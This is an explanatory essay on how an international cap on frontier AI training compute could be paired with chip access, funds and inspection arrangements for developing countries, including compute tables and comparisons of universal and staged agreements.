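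Export restrictions are harder to trade because they serve several purposes. In January 2026 the United States set conditions for some chip sales to China, including customer checks and a cap on shipments of a product at half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. An agreement on frontier limits could replace some national controls with one rule for all members that lets inspected data centres buy chips. It would not lift American sanctions on countries such as Cuba.

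A training ceiling would have a limited effect on policy space. Governments could not carry out or host very large training runs, but they could still decide how to regulate data, schools, hiring software and their own purchases of AI. Negotiators could write this explicitly into the agreement without reducing safety.

A say in decisions is the easiest demand to meet. But in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the executive council would start with the United States and China and add states with significant power or leverage over AI. Most of the G77 would not qualify. Members could instead let a small technical council set thresholds and have a board with equal numbers from developed and developing countries control the money, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund.

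### How much computing power is safe to share?

The regional centre in the earlier cost example had 1,000 accelerators. If each carries out an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak for typical training, the centre does 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A single job using the whole centre for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) could therefore use about 10²⁴ operations.

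The table compares that centre with ten linked centres of the same size and with one large commercial operator. The commercial column is based on Megaspeed, a Singaporean operator with sites in Malaysia. Over two years its purchases from Nvidia came to more than $4.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal. At the $50,000 per accelerator and server assumed earlier, that would buy about 96,000 accelerators.

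| Size of training run (operations) | One centre (1,000 accelerators) | Ten linked centres (10,000) | Commercial operator (96,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | About 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | About 8 years | About 10 months | 30 days |

One aid-funded centre is no threat to a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, because its chips would be obsolete long before they had performed that many. The commercial operator could reach the ceiling in a month if all its chips could work together, so inspectors should worry much more about large commercial sites than about centres supported by a UN fund.

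Ten centres pooled together could reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, though slow connections between distant sites would waste some of their capacity. An agreement would therefore have to count linked centres as one, as the new American rule does, and require approval for any large job that runs on several of them. Users could still share data, staff and spare machine time.

Better algorithms matter even more over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 81 times fewer, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The single centre could then complete the training in 36 days, well below a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. Ten linked centres could complete it in about a month after only two years of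 such improvement.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary improvement. So an agreement would have to lower its ceiling regularly or restrict research, and either would gradually bring the aid-funded centres within its scope. Inspectors would find it easier to install monitoring when a centre opens than to demand it later from a government that believed its centre was exempt.

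Who gives something up also depends on the level of the ceiling. A limit of 10²⁶ operations falls on a handful of rich companies, while the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose would also fall on a regional centre in Africa. In four months, that centre could perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that they estimate went into training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from 2025. Even the small national centre with 100 accelerators described earlier would exceed their 16-chip limit and need permanent monitoring. Developing countries would give up more under a strict agreement than under a lenient one, so they should receive more in return.

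### Do developing countries have anything to withhold?

Most developing countries have very little bargaining power today, because they don't make advanced chips or host large data centres. An American official might reasonably ask why the United States should offer access in return for the consent of a government that could not break the limits if it tried.

A few developing countries do have leverage. The United States would not have written a rule about data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia if they didn't matter. These governments can also supply information that inspectors need. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. But the rule also shows that Washington can threaten a host country's access to chips and markets instead of offering something in return.

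Threats work less well if the host country has other suppliers or if dozens of countries need watching. As the computing needed for a given capability falls, more countries will be able to host a dangerous training run, so the consent of today's minor states should become more valuable. Frontier AI states therefore have a reason to sign them up early, when a modest package might still be enough, but the minor states have a reason to wait unless early members get better terms.

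### Why would frontier AI states pay to be restrained?

Frontier AI states would not agree to this trade if payment were its only result. A government that sees AI as a source of wealth and military power will not stop training models because Kenya or Lesotho asks it to, let alone pay to do so. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The positions both governments took in Shenzhen a year later were still far from supporting one.

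Payment makes more sense once the United States and China have decided to stop for their own reasons. If a third country could undo the effect of their restraint within a couple of years, paying for help with monitoring would protect it, and a $3 billion fund would be small compared with what their companies would forgo. The decision to stop has to come first, because a better offer from the G77 cannot substitute for it.

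There are also commercial reasons to share access. Dennis and colleagues note that subsidised access can win customers and diplomatic support. But these motives already produce export loans and training courses without requiring anyone to accept a limit. They may even work against limits, because a company that wins customers abroad wants to sell them its next, more capable model.

### Would the limits preserve today's hierarchy?

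The limits could preserve the lead of the countries and companies that already have frontier AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban even new training runs smaller than those behind some 2025 models, while allowing people to keep using existing models. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, but the best closed models would still belong to a few companies, and no newcomer could train an equivalent. The United States and China would also have the most chips when the limits ended, so they would restart with a lead.

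Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that benefit sharing will reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China rather than help the rest of the world. A country that receives services on another country's terms may become more dependent on that country, even if its own hospitals improve.

However, the absence of limits also favours the leaders. Export controls hold other countries back while American companies keep advancing, whereas a common ceiling would at least stop the leaders from moving further ahead. For the ceiling to be fair, members without frontier companies would need guaranteed use of the existing closed models that it bars others from building, regular reviews of the ceiling, and a vote on when to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project might be one condition for ending the halt. Shared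 ownership of that project would do more for equality than another training programme, though India or Brazil might still refuse the deal.

### Would the promises last?

Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier AI states could go back on their commitments and leave recipients worse off than if they had never relied on them. They also warn that a supplier could coerce a government by threatening to cut access unless it supports the supplier on an unrelated issue.

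A deal would need more than one kind of benefit, because each side wants protection from the other. Benefits that a supplier can withdraw, such as cloud time and hosted models, help enforce the agreement but leave recipients at risk of being cut off. Buildings, delivered chips and downloaded models are hard to take back, so recipients are secure but have much less reason to keep complying.

A mixture of upfront and continuing benefits would be more stable. Suppliers could provide buildings, power connections and older open models at the start, then supply newer models and replacement chips to members that pass inspections. Donors could pay several years' funding into an account that no single government controls. Only an independent panel should be able to suspend access, and only for breaches of the AI agreement, so that a supplier could not punish a member for its vote on Taiwan or Gaza.

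Such a panel could not force an American company to keep its servers on. Recipients' most effective remedy would be the right to suspend their own duties, including inspections, if promised access stopped. A small state would gain little from using this right alone, but a large group using it together could seriously damage the monitoring system.

### One package, or a small agreement that others can join?

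In a single universal package, all states would settle limits and benefits together. Developing countries would negotiate before the limits were set, while they could still trade their consent for benefits. The G77 could also stay united. A text with nearly universal support would make it easier to act against a state that broke the rules.

A universal negotiation would be slow. Even the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, is only meant to reach common understandings. The negotiation would also attract demands on sanctions, data and human rights that have little to do with training ceilings. If algorithms improve at the rate assumed above, a ceiling set at the start of a four-year negotiation would be 81 times too high by the end to prevent the capability it targeted.

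A small agreement could begin with the United States and China and quickly add the states that matter most for enforcement. Dennis and colleagues note that American chip controls already depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The obvious additions from the developing world would be Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, India and Brazil, which would get secure access to chips in exchange for inspections.

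Scher and colleagues also prefer to build up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The US-China incident channel could be one stage, followed by shared tests and then mutual inspections. But the Group of 77 would object if the two powers settled everything first and invited the rest afterwards. The promised benefits would also probably arrive after the limits, as they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

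The small agreement still looks like the better route if its founding text includes the access fund, published terms for joining, and seats for developing countries that host large data centres. Duties should vary with capability. Lesotho might only have to report groups of chips above an agreed size and refuse to host prohibited runs, and the fund would pay for its checks. The UAE would have to accept permanent inspectors.

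Basic help should not wait for a deal on limits. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk measures such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Giving this help unconditionally may sacrifice some bargaining power, but the poorest countries have so little ability to break a frontier limit that withholding connectivity and skills from them would add almost no safety. Larger allocations of chips and access to the newest models, however, could matter to enforcement, so a supplier has good reason to keep them for members that accept inspections.
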